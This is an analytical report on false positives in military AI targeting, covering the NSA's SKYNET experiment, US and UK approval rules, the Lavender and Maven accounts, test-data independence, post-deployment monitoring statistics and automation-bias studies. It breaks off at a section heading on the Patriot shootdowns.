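US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from June 2012, leaked by Edward Snowden and published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe an experiment in finding al-Qaeda couriers through phone metadata. This metadata records where a phone has been and whom it has called, but not the content of the calls. The NSA wanted to scan about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan for people who behaved like known couriers.

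The NSA started with seven couriers' phones. It hid one at a time, trained a model on the other six and on 100,000 random phones, and tested whether the model could find the hidden one. It assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. An early method, which compared each phone with the couriers' average behavior, had a false positive rate of 20% when it missed half of the couriers. At the same miss rate, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, cut the false positive rate to 0.18%, and adding phones from NSA reports containing the word "courier" cut it to 0.008%.

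Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones means about 99,000 false positives. Even a rate of 0.008% means 4,400. The slides include no estimate of the number of couriers. If there were 1,000, a model that found half of them at the lower rate would have a precision of about 10%. If there were 100, its precision would be about 1%.

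The test was also very small. Finding four of seven couriers is compatible with a true detection rate from about 18% to 90%. The 0.008% is roughly eight phones out of 100,000. Another measure on the same slide, based on how near the top a model ranks a hidden courier, got worse when the NSA added the extra phones.

The NSA had kept only those extra phones that showed "interesting" travel patterns, the kind of behavior the model was meant to detect. To judge the results on the full 55 million, the agency counted how many of the 500 highest scorers were already under surveillance. It found 21, compared with the 0.64 expected by chance. The model had clearly learned something, but this test measured agreement with earlier suspicions. The slides do not establish whether the other 479 were couriers or civilians.

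One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore. It does not rank him first among all 55 million. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and gives him a terrorist watch-list number, which suggests, as The Intercept (2015) noted, that the government suspected him before the model flagged him. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member. His job involved traveling to meet militants, and he had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages. A model built to detect courier-like behavior could plausibly give him a high score even if the software worked correctly. The flag might have been useful as a lead to bin Laden's circle, but it would have been a false positive if treated as evidence that he was a fighter.

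The slides do not show that a SKYNET score led to a strike. They describe the results as preliminary, and a second presentation published by The Intercept lists the courier models as one of several tools, with people evaluating and prioritizing the travel reports. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* still suggested that many people killed on the basis of metadata may have been innocent. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but that does not connect this program to any particular death. The public does not know what threshold, if any, the NSA used after the experiment, or what happened to the people who scored above it. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about the program.

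## How militaries set thresholds before use

The United States and Britain publish rules on who must test and approve military AI. The rules set no maximum false positive rate, and neither country publishes the scores at which its software flags a target. Officials have to work out those numbers themselves, and the law they work under doesn't specify them either.

### What the law requires of an attacker

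The rule of distinction in international humanitarian law allows attacks only on fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Its most detailed version is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires whoever plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.

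Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, while the United States and Israel have not, but customary law still requires them to distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions. The presumption that people and objects are protected in cases of doubt is more contested. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Until July 2023, the Pentagon denied in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained any such presumption. It then revised the manual to instruct attackers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

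When software helps identify targets, the duty to verify them may matter more than the presumption of civilian status. A high score from the software doesn't excuse an officer from a feasible check, such as watching a house for another hour when nobody is in danger. There is much less time to check a vehicle that is firing on troops, so a headquarters might reasonably set different thresholds for the two cases.

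### Whether doubt can be a number

The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt makes someone a civilian. One chance in ten might be enough, or one in a hundred.

The argument for setting a numerical threshold is that commanders who use the software accept some error rate anyway. A commander who acts on a list with 90% precision has accepted one error in ten, even if nobody records that figure. Recording it lets a superior reject it and lets testers check whether the system meets it. Without a number, two officers who both demand "reasonable certainty" may not realize that they have very different error rates in mind.

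Many lawyers resist setting one number for how certain an attacker must be in every attack. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC wrote that the certainty required must reflect what an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, two specialists in the law of targeting, argued in 2019 that it also varies with the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do.

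Another objection is that precision is measured across a whole list of people, while the law protects each of them individually. Suppose that software flags 100 men and 90 of them are fighters. An officer who knows nothing else about one of these men must assume a 10% chance that the man is not a fighter. Reading his messages or watching where he goes in the morning might settle the question, and the law requires such a check if it is feasible. An approved error rate could easily discourage these checks, because once headquarters has accepted 10%, nobody may feel obliged to investigate each man.

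These positions are compatible if the number is only a minimum standard for the software. A military could refuse to use any system whose measured precision fell below an agreed level, and still require someone to check each person. This doesn't settle what the level should be, and it would work only if the system performed as well in the field as it did in tests.

### Who approves what

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The British equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. The table shows how a new system moves through each.

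| Step | United States, Directive 3000.09 | Britain, JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirement | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses military requirements; the research under secretary oversees minimum standards of risk and reliability | Project teams set targets for a defined operating context |
| Testing | The armed service that owns the weapon tests it; a separate test office approves operational test plans for major programs | Project teams and suppliers gather the evidence; a senior officer in each organization ensures that it is adequate |
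| Legal review | Lawyers review the weapon in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel | Projects must take legal advice at the start and at later stages |
| Approval | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before development and again before fielding | Depends on the risk rating, from the organization itself up to ministers |
| Later changes | A new senior review if the change is substantial | A new risk assessment if the change could alter the overall risk |

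Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain must carry out these legal reviews as a party to the treaty, and the United States carries them out under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish the result or let anyone else check it.

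To judge whether an autonomous drone can distinguish tanks from tractors, a reviewer needs its error rates in the places where the military will use it. A drone might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town, so a sensible approval would come with conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets counts as a "means or method of warfare". If it doesn't, Article 36 doesn't require a review.

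### Gaps in the American rules

Directive 3000.09 asks designers to minimize unintended attacks, but it defines this as reducing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything. The directive therefore leaves officials to decide how to balance false positives against misses.

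It is also unclear who may change the threshold in the field. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its testing and approval. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or environment "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Lowering a threshold doesn't change the model's weights, so a commander might see it as a routine adjustment. Yet it can lead the system to flag 100 times as many civilians, as in the earlier example of a million people. The Pentagon's test office can order extra tests when a system gets a new "operating state", and it could treat a new threshold as one, but the directive does not mention decision thresholds.

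The largest group of weapons exempt from the senior review is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Whether a weapon qualifies can depend on the procedure for using it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The same drone could be exempt from the American review yet fall under the definition being discussed in Geneva, because the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, while the Geneva definition depends on what the weapon can do.

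An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, their software has to determine which vehicles belonged to the group. The directive doesn't specify whether the original order still covers that decision.

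The directive's most important gap is decision-support systems, which it excludes because they are not weapons. If Maven marks a building, an officer selects it, and an ordinary missile hits it, the directive does not require any under secretary to have approved the software. The Pentagon's AI principles call for testing throughout a system's life but don't provide a comparable approval process.

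Officials sometimes describe the rules as stricter than they are. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2012 version contained no such requirement, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the 2023 version calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the appropriate level depends on the circumstances.

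Outsiders can't see how strictly officials apply the review process for autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to identify any weapon that had gone through it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

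### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, and the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the process. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports the fixed schedule but argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon, because readers still associate the term with drones and missiles rather than software. The memorandum also ordered officials to draft standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and to plan a test range.

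The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's June draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records could include the threshold, which would be an improvement. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. The House version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would survive.

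The office that would have to enforce such testing has meanwhile shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff from 94 to 46. Liang reports that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth justified the 2025 cut by saying that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services do run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, and the office exists partly to provide a second opinion.

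### The British approach

JSP 936 covers decision-support tools and software that recognizes objects in surveillance images, so it would apply to a British system like Maven. Teams must set performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the system, and show that it meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the software replaces or assists people, the team has to consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. One suggested standard is "Globally At Least Equivalent", which requires overall performance to be no worse than before.

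The approval level depends on an ethical risk rating. Cases rated critical or severe go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while minor and moderate ones stay within the organization that runs the project. AI that contributes to physical attacks gets special attention. The rating counts only the risk that would remain if safeguards worked as intended. If a team wrongly assumes that human reviewers will catch most false positives, the project may get a lower rating than it deserves and never reach the people who might have refused it.

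The directive has firmer rules for stopping a system than for setting its threshold. If a deployed system operates outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. Every major organization in the ministry has now appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal. But a cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. The ethical risk assessment toolkit is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defense project teams. A 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, listed by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive.

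These rules are incomplete, but they are more specific than what some other powers have published. China has endorsed safety and human control in general terms but has not adopted formal principles like the American and British ones, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of a military changing a threshold is an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The Israeli military rejects the account.

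According to these sources, developers trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score. One source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included civil defense workers because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Others said the system sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had a militant's old phone.

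About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand. They found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas (the system's precision), and the army then authorized sweeping use of the lists. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 errors, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%. At its peak, the system reportedly marked 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

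The true number could have been higher, because the sample tested only the threshold in force at the time. The sources said the threshold moved with the demand for targets. On days when too few people scored high enough, officers under pressure from their superiors attacked people with lower scores. Lowering a threshold normally adds weaker cases. To illustrate with invented list sizes, suppose the original list had 20,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names, 30% of them wrong. The combined list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%, but officers could still cite the sample as evidence of 90% accuracy.

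The review before a strike reportedly took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officer could catch cases where the system had confused a woman with a male relative, but not cases where it had wrongly flagged a man, such as a shopkeeper, because of the phone he carried.

The Israeli military responded that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions. It also denied having a policy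 of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

A week later, the Guardian reported on a video of a February 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. He described using machine learning to find unknown members of an armed group from a few known ones, and said the military had used the method in Gaza in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military doesn't use AI to identify such people. But he stressed that people made the decisions, and the tool he described may not have been Lavender. The talk took place before the war, so it can't show how long officers spent on each case or where they set the threshold.

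Logs of those reviews would help settle the dispute, but neither the logs nor the sample is public. Favorable descriptions of Lavender are no better supported by data. The Belfer Center paper credits it with "high-precision targeting" but gives no error rate.

If the sources are right, the legal problems went beyond Lavender's 10% error rate. Officers who spent 20 seconds on a check when they had time for a fuller one would have failed in their duty to verify, even if the list had been 99% accurate. If, as the military says, a score was only a lead, the analysts' later work matters more than Lavender's precision.

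### Maven's accuracy figures

According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. Air Force Times reported the same figures in 2026, but they predate the war with Iran by two years. No newer figures appear to be public, and the models may have improved since.

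If a system identifies 60% of objects correctly, it doesn't follow that 40% of strikes hit the wrong thing. The system might miss the other objects or mislabel them, and only some of those mistakes would be false positives. The figures also measure only image recognition, whereas the Maven Smart System combines images with many other sources, and officers are supposed to review each target. By the British standard, software with these results could not replace the analysts, though analysts who used it might still do better than analysts or software alone.

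Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of test conditions. Suppose a tenth of the test images were taken in bad weather and Maven got 30% of those right. To reach 60% overall, it would have to get about 63% of the others right. In a theater with bad weather half the time, the same software would be right only about 47% of the time.

The lack of newer figures is serious because of the scale of the Iran war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If 1% of those targets had been wrongly identified, there would have been more than 130 mistaken strikes.

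### Testing with secret data

To choose a threshold properly, developers need at least three sets of labeled examples. They train the model on the first and choose the threshold using the second. Someone then measures the error rates on the third, which the developers have never seen. If the developers see the third set and adjust the system to it, the measured error rates will be too low.

Secrecy makes it difficult to keep the test set independent. Few people have the necessary clearance, and the same analysts may have labeled the training and test pictures, which may also come from the same archive. Vendors may have no realistic military data. Some contracts let them receive military benchmark datasets, which helps them improve their models. But once a vendor has tuned a model on a benchmark, the military needs a different benchmark to test it.

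The third set also has to be large. To be 95% confident that a system's false positive rate is below 0.01%, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 examples of non-targets with no false alarms. They would need another 30,000 for each climate or region where they wanted the same assurance. An archive built by people looking for missile launchers may not contain that many carefully labeled pictures of non-targets such as farm trucks.

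A system can perform poorly when conditions in the field differ from those in testing. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson told Defense One that it was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The system had learned from views of a single missile at an angle, then had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. Camouflage can have a similar effect. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives against targets in the open.

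An ally that buys such a system can test it on its own network with its own classified images and share only the results with the vendor. This would show how often the software fails in the places the ally cares about, but probably not why. The ally would also have to trust the vendor's account of the training data. Under JSP 936, if a supplier can't provide full visibility, the team should find another way to understand the system well enough, but the directive doesn't specify how.

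Joint operations require even more trust, because an ally may receive a target without seeing the software that flagged it. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners work under three different policies on human judgment in targeting. An Australian officer who receives a target from an American unit may not know the threshold, the system's false positive rate or how carefully anyone checked the result. The sending unit could attach all of this to the target file without revealing training data, though an enemy who obtained the threshold might find it easier to stay below it.

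Vendors also have to trust the military, because if a model fails on a classified image, the company may receive only a description of the failure and have to guess at the cause. The White House memorandum also requires that no company be able to materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a vendor that finds a fault can't just send out a fix. The memorandum directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to start exchanging data and models for shared missions. That could give one agency a test set that another agency's developers had never seen, if the owners agreed to share it.

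## How systems are monitored after deployment

Tests before deployment estimate how often a system will be wrong, and monitoring checks whether that estimate still holds in the field as the weather, the enemy and the software change. The most important figure is precision, the share of the system's detections that are real targets. Monitors also need to know how many targets the system misses, whether detections scored 0.9 are still correct as often as they were in testing, and how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

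These measurements all depend on knowing who or what each target was. An army that bombs the wrong house may never find out, because the strike destroys much of the evidence, the site may be in enemy territory, and the two sides have reasons to describe the dead differently. By contrast, a bank that wrongly blocks a customer's card usually hears about it the same day.

### Why the known errors are a biased sample

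Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and 100 of them hit civilians by mistake. Half of those 100 strikes hit family homes in a city, where neighbors, hospitals and journalists notice. The other half kill men who were alone in the countryside.

| | Mistaken strikes | Mistakes the military learns of |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in the city | 50 | 30 |
| Men alone in the countryside | 50 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 31 |

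The error rate in the military's records is 3.1%, but the true rate is 10%. Nearly all the recorded mistakes happen in the city, so developers would work on those and neglect the half of all mistakes that happen elsewhere. Tracking the known errors over time doesn't solve this. If journalists have to leave the city, the number of known errors will fall even though the software hasn't improved.

Militaries rarely follow up on the targets they reject. If officers turn down 200 of the system's proposals, they may have saved 200 civilians or let 200 fighters go. Nobody can tell which unless analysts keep investigating some of the people the force decided not to attack. Analysts also need to investigate some of the people who scored below the threshold to learn whether the system missed fighters.

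Retraining can make the bias worse. If developers label everyone killed in a strike as a fighter unless someone has proved otherwise, 69 of the 100 mistakes in the example will enter the training data as correct identifications.

### How many random checks are enough

A second team can avoid the reporting bias by picking cases at random and vetting them again from the beginning. It should do this before the strike where possible, while the evidence is intact and there is still time to stop a mistake. It shouldn't see the software's score or the first team's conclusion.

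If the team checks *n* random cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The team therefore needs about 300 checks without an error to support a claim that fewer than 1% of targets are wrong. After only 20 such checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. If the team finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 470 checks.

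Even if a second team had checked a random 300 of the 1,000 or more targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran and found no errors, there could still have been about eight mistaken strikes that day. (The limit is slightly below 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of targets checked, because the sample is a large share of the total.) If a thorough check takes two hours, 300 checks would occupy 75 analysts for an eight-hour shift, but the force's targeting cell may have only 20 people. To support a claim that the error rate is under 0.1%, the team would have to check every target for three days and find no errors.

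The team could check 30 targets a day for ten days. But by then the force would have struck 10,000 targets, and an error rate of 1% would mean 100 mistaken strikes. The count also has to restart whenever the software changes. If a new version arrived every week, the team would complete only 210 checks per version, too few to support a claim that the error rate is below about 1.4%.

The formula assumes that the second team catches every error. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. At least some checks also need new evidence, such as another drone flight over the house, because the same intelligence could mislead both teams.

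Monitors should report the number of errors as well as the error rate. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 1% of the targets were wrong in both cases, errors would rise from one a year to about 180.

### Drift and old intelligence

Drift is a fall in a system's accuracy because the world no longer resembles its training data. Monitors can look for early signs of it without knowing the truth about any target, by comparing the data coming in with the data used for training. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts both sets into categories and adds up this quantity for each category:

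(field share − training share) × ln(field share / training share)

For example, suppose that 70% of a model's training pictures showed desert, 20% towns and 10% farmland. In the field, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. The index is 0.17 + 0.14 + 0.07 = 0.38. Lenders who use the index to monitor credit scores often treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. A military that used the same threshold would then have people label a batch of new pictures to find out whether accuracy had fallen.

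An alarm doesn't prove that the model has become worse, because the model may work well on images of towns. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that it hasn't. If a militia sells its pickup trucks to farmers, the images will look the same as before and trigger no alarm, but the trucks will no longer be targets.

A falling base rate is also hard to spot in the incoming data. In the earlier example of a million people, a system that found 90% of 1,000 fighters at a false positive rate of 0.1% had a precision of 47%. If half of the fighters die or flee, the population shrinks by only 500 people, but the system's precision falls to 31%. Precision may fall just as commanders want more names. A former senior military official quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) said that about two weeks into a conflict, forces have gone through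 their prepared list and start demanding new targets.

Old intelligence is easier to detect. Each fact in a target file can carry a date and a time limit, perhaps minutes for the position of a truck and months for the use of a building. Software can then block the file when any fact expires, even if the model that proposed the target is opaque. The date has to be when someone last observed the fact. If it is when someone last saved the file, an outdated record of a building that became a school years ago could pass as current. Outdated target data reportedly contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

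### Logs, overrides and damage assessments

A useful log records the model version, the threshold in use, the score, what the reviewer saw and decided, and how long the review took. It also needs a random sample of the cases that scored below the threshold, because without one monitors cannot estimate misses. The military's own monitors could read these logs from the start, unlike the sealed records proposed for treaties. If the sources who described Lavender are right, monitors reading such a log would have seen within days that officers were lowering the threshold and spending 20 seconds on each review.

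Language models need a different kind of log, because they often give an answer without a score. Monitors would have to keep the question, the documents the model drew on and the full answer, since asking the same question later may produce a different answer.

Logs also show the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. This rate is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether people rejected the right recommendations. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If careful reviewers reject exactly those 100 and careless reviewers reject 100 at random, both groups have an override rate of 10%, but the careless group accepts about 90 of the wrong recommendations. A sudden drop from 10% to 1% is still worth investigating, especially if nobody has improved the software.

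Planted errors would give a better measure. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and count how many screeners notice. A targeting office could likewise mix in files it knew to be wrong, provided it had a very reliable way to keep them from reaching an aircrew.

Even a perfect reviewer can only override what appears on the screen. Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs them. If the software highlights one building and filters out a better target next door, the reviewer can't override the omission because it never appears on the screen, and the override rate doesn't change.

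After a strike, analysts usually assess whether the weapon hit and destroyed its target. By that standard, a strike on a house can count as a success even if the wrong family lived there. To assess civilian harm, investigators have to find out who died, which may take weeks of work with witnesses, hospital records and local reports. The Pentagon has cut the staff who do this. To help with monitoring, civilian harm assessments would have to be linked to the system's logs and include some randomly chosen strikes that nobody had complained about.

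### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

People may rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject it despite good evidence for following it (algorithm aversion). Both tendencies can lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

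In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then got advice and could change the answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

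In one experiment, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The estimate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people more trusting, which is a reason to be wary of very short training courses. But the experiment didn't assign people their knowledge at random, so something else about them could explain the pattern. The figures also combine switches to right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on AI, not mistakes.

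In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8% of following it and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

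Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. They describe an analysis of cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 516 cadet trials is nearly equal to the roughly 524 easier trials with AI advice that 236 cadets would have seen in total. The count therefore seems to include cases where a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with, which isn't aversion.

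The cadets had more training in AI than the civilians, but the study can't show that training caused the difference. They volunteered for a small amount of course credit and were looking at pictures in a survey, with no lives at stake. They changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but a vendor's inflated accuracy claim could have the same effect.

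Reliable software can make people less careful. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may not look closely at the next one.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the two experiments closest to real targeting, which used a replica of a real AI targeting system's interface. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They approved strikes more readily when the recommendation came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when they were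 given more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results don't fit well with the idea that soldiers simply approve whatever a computer suggests. But a preference for human sources doesn't show that people would catch a wrong target, since they might approve too many targets from both humans and software. Closing the gap between how people treat the two helps only if the software's recommendations are good. The participants also weren't working through hundreds of files while their superiors demanded more targets, as +972 Magazine's sources said officers did in Gaza.

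Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. An officer who approves a weak case because the rules allow it isn't showing automation bias. Better training might reduce automation bias, but it won't fix a rule that accepts too many errors.

The aircraft experiments did not involve language models, which can give fluent explanations for wrong answers. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes a testing gap for these models, which militaries adopted for targeting later than image recognition, and calls for assessing systems under the conditions in which militaries use them.

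### Changes that should require a new approval

An approval is based on evidence about a particular model, threshold and place. When any of these changes, the old error rates may no longer apply. The table compares what the American directive on autonomous weapons and the British directive on military AI require after five kinds of change.

| Change | Why it matters | United States, Directive 3000.09 | Britain, JSP 936 |
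|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Fixing one error can cause others | New tests; a new senior review if the algorithms "substantially differ" | Tests of both old and new behavior |
| New theater | Terrain, civilian habits and the base rate all differ | New senior review if the environment substantially differs from the approved one | A fresh look at human control and responsibility; a new risk assessment if the overall risk may change |
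| Lower threshold | The system flags more civilians | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by name; a new risk assessment if the changed output may alter the overall risk |
| Vendor update | The user may not know what changed | Same as for retraining | Same as for retraining, plus new evidence after major changes to the host computer |
| New enemy decoys | The model may mistake civilian objects for targets, or miss real ones | New senior review if expected countermeasures substantially differ | No specific trigger; users must monitor the operating environment |

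Sending every small change to senior officials would delay urgent repairs. A military could let a local commander raise a threshold immediately, since that reduces false positives, and require outside approval to lower it. But raising it also means the system will miss more real threats to the commander's own troops.

Before approving a lower threshold, a second team should sample only the cases that the change would add. In the earlier example with invented list sizes, a sample from the combined list would show an error rate of about 19%, even though the rate among the added names is 30%.

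### Who has to do the monitoring

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires officials to verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval. The regime must identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon. The armed service or agency that owns the weapon provides for the monitoring, in coordination with the Pentagon's test office and its under secretary for research. The test office sets standards for collecting data after fielding, but the directive doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of random checks.

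These rules don't cover decision-support systems. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101*, a manual on operational testing, may cover some of those systems because it applies to AI-enabled systems more generally. The test office issued it in December 2024, five months before Hegseth ordered the office to cut about half its staff. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a Pentagon toolkit for responsible AI, asks project teams whether they will watch for risks such as someone repurposing the system. The question is useful, but it doesn't set a standard that a system could fail.

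In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires users to monitor performance at "an appropriate rate", which it does not define. It recommends, but does not require, that a relevant expert check the output when AI supports important or risky decisions. Each major organization's board must send one of the ministry's most senior civil servants an annual statement on AI ethics, backed by evidence that others can audit. This gives someone outside the unit a chance to spot a problem, but in a war an annual statement could come too late.

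NATO's principles for responsible military AI call for testing throughout a system's life. In November 2024, a NATO review board was still developing a standard for certifying that systems follow responsible practices, according to JSP 936. Until allies apply a common standard, a commander who receives a target from another country has to rely on that country's monitoring.

All these rules let the owner or user of a system decide how often to check it and how many errors are too many. For a decision-support system, the owner or user may be a headquarters that is under pressure to produce targets. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was tracking how AI affects the people who use it. A former official who had worked to deploy AI in combat said of such monitoring that "maybe that hasn't been put in place", and blamed the pace and urgency of the work.

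## How errors are traced: the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab school strike

A false positive can begin with a misclassification, an outdated record or a commander's order, and each needs a different fix. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the batteries' software had classified as missiles. In February 2026, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, that a target database reportedly still listed as a naval facility. British and American investigators published their main findings on the Patriot cases, but most of what the public knows about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials.

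### How a landing Tornado became a missile

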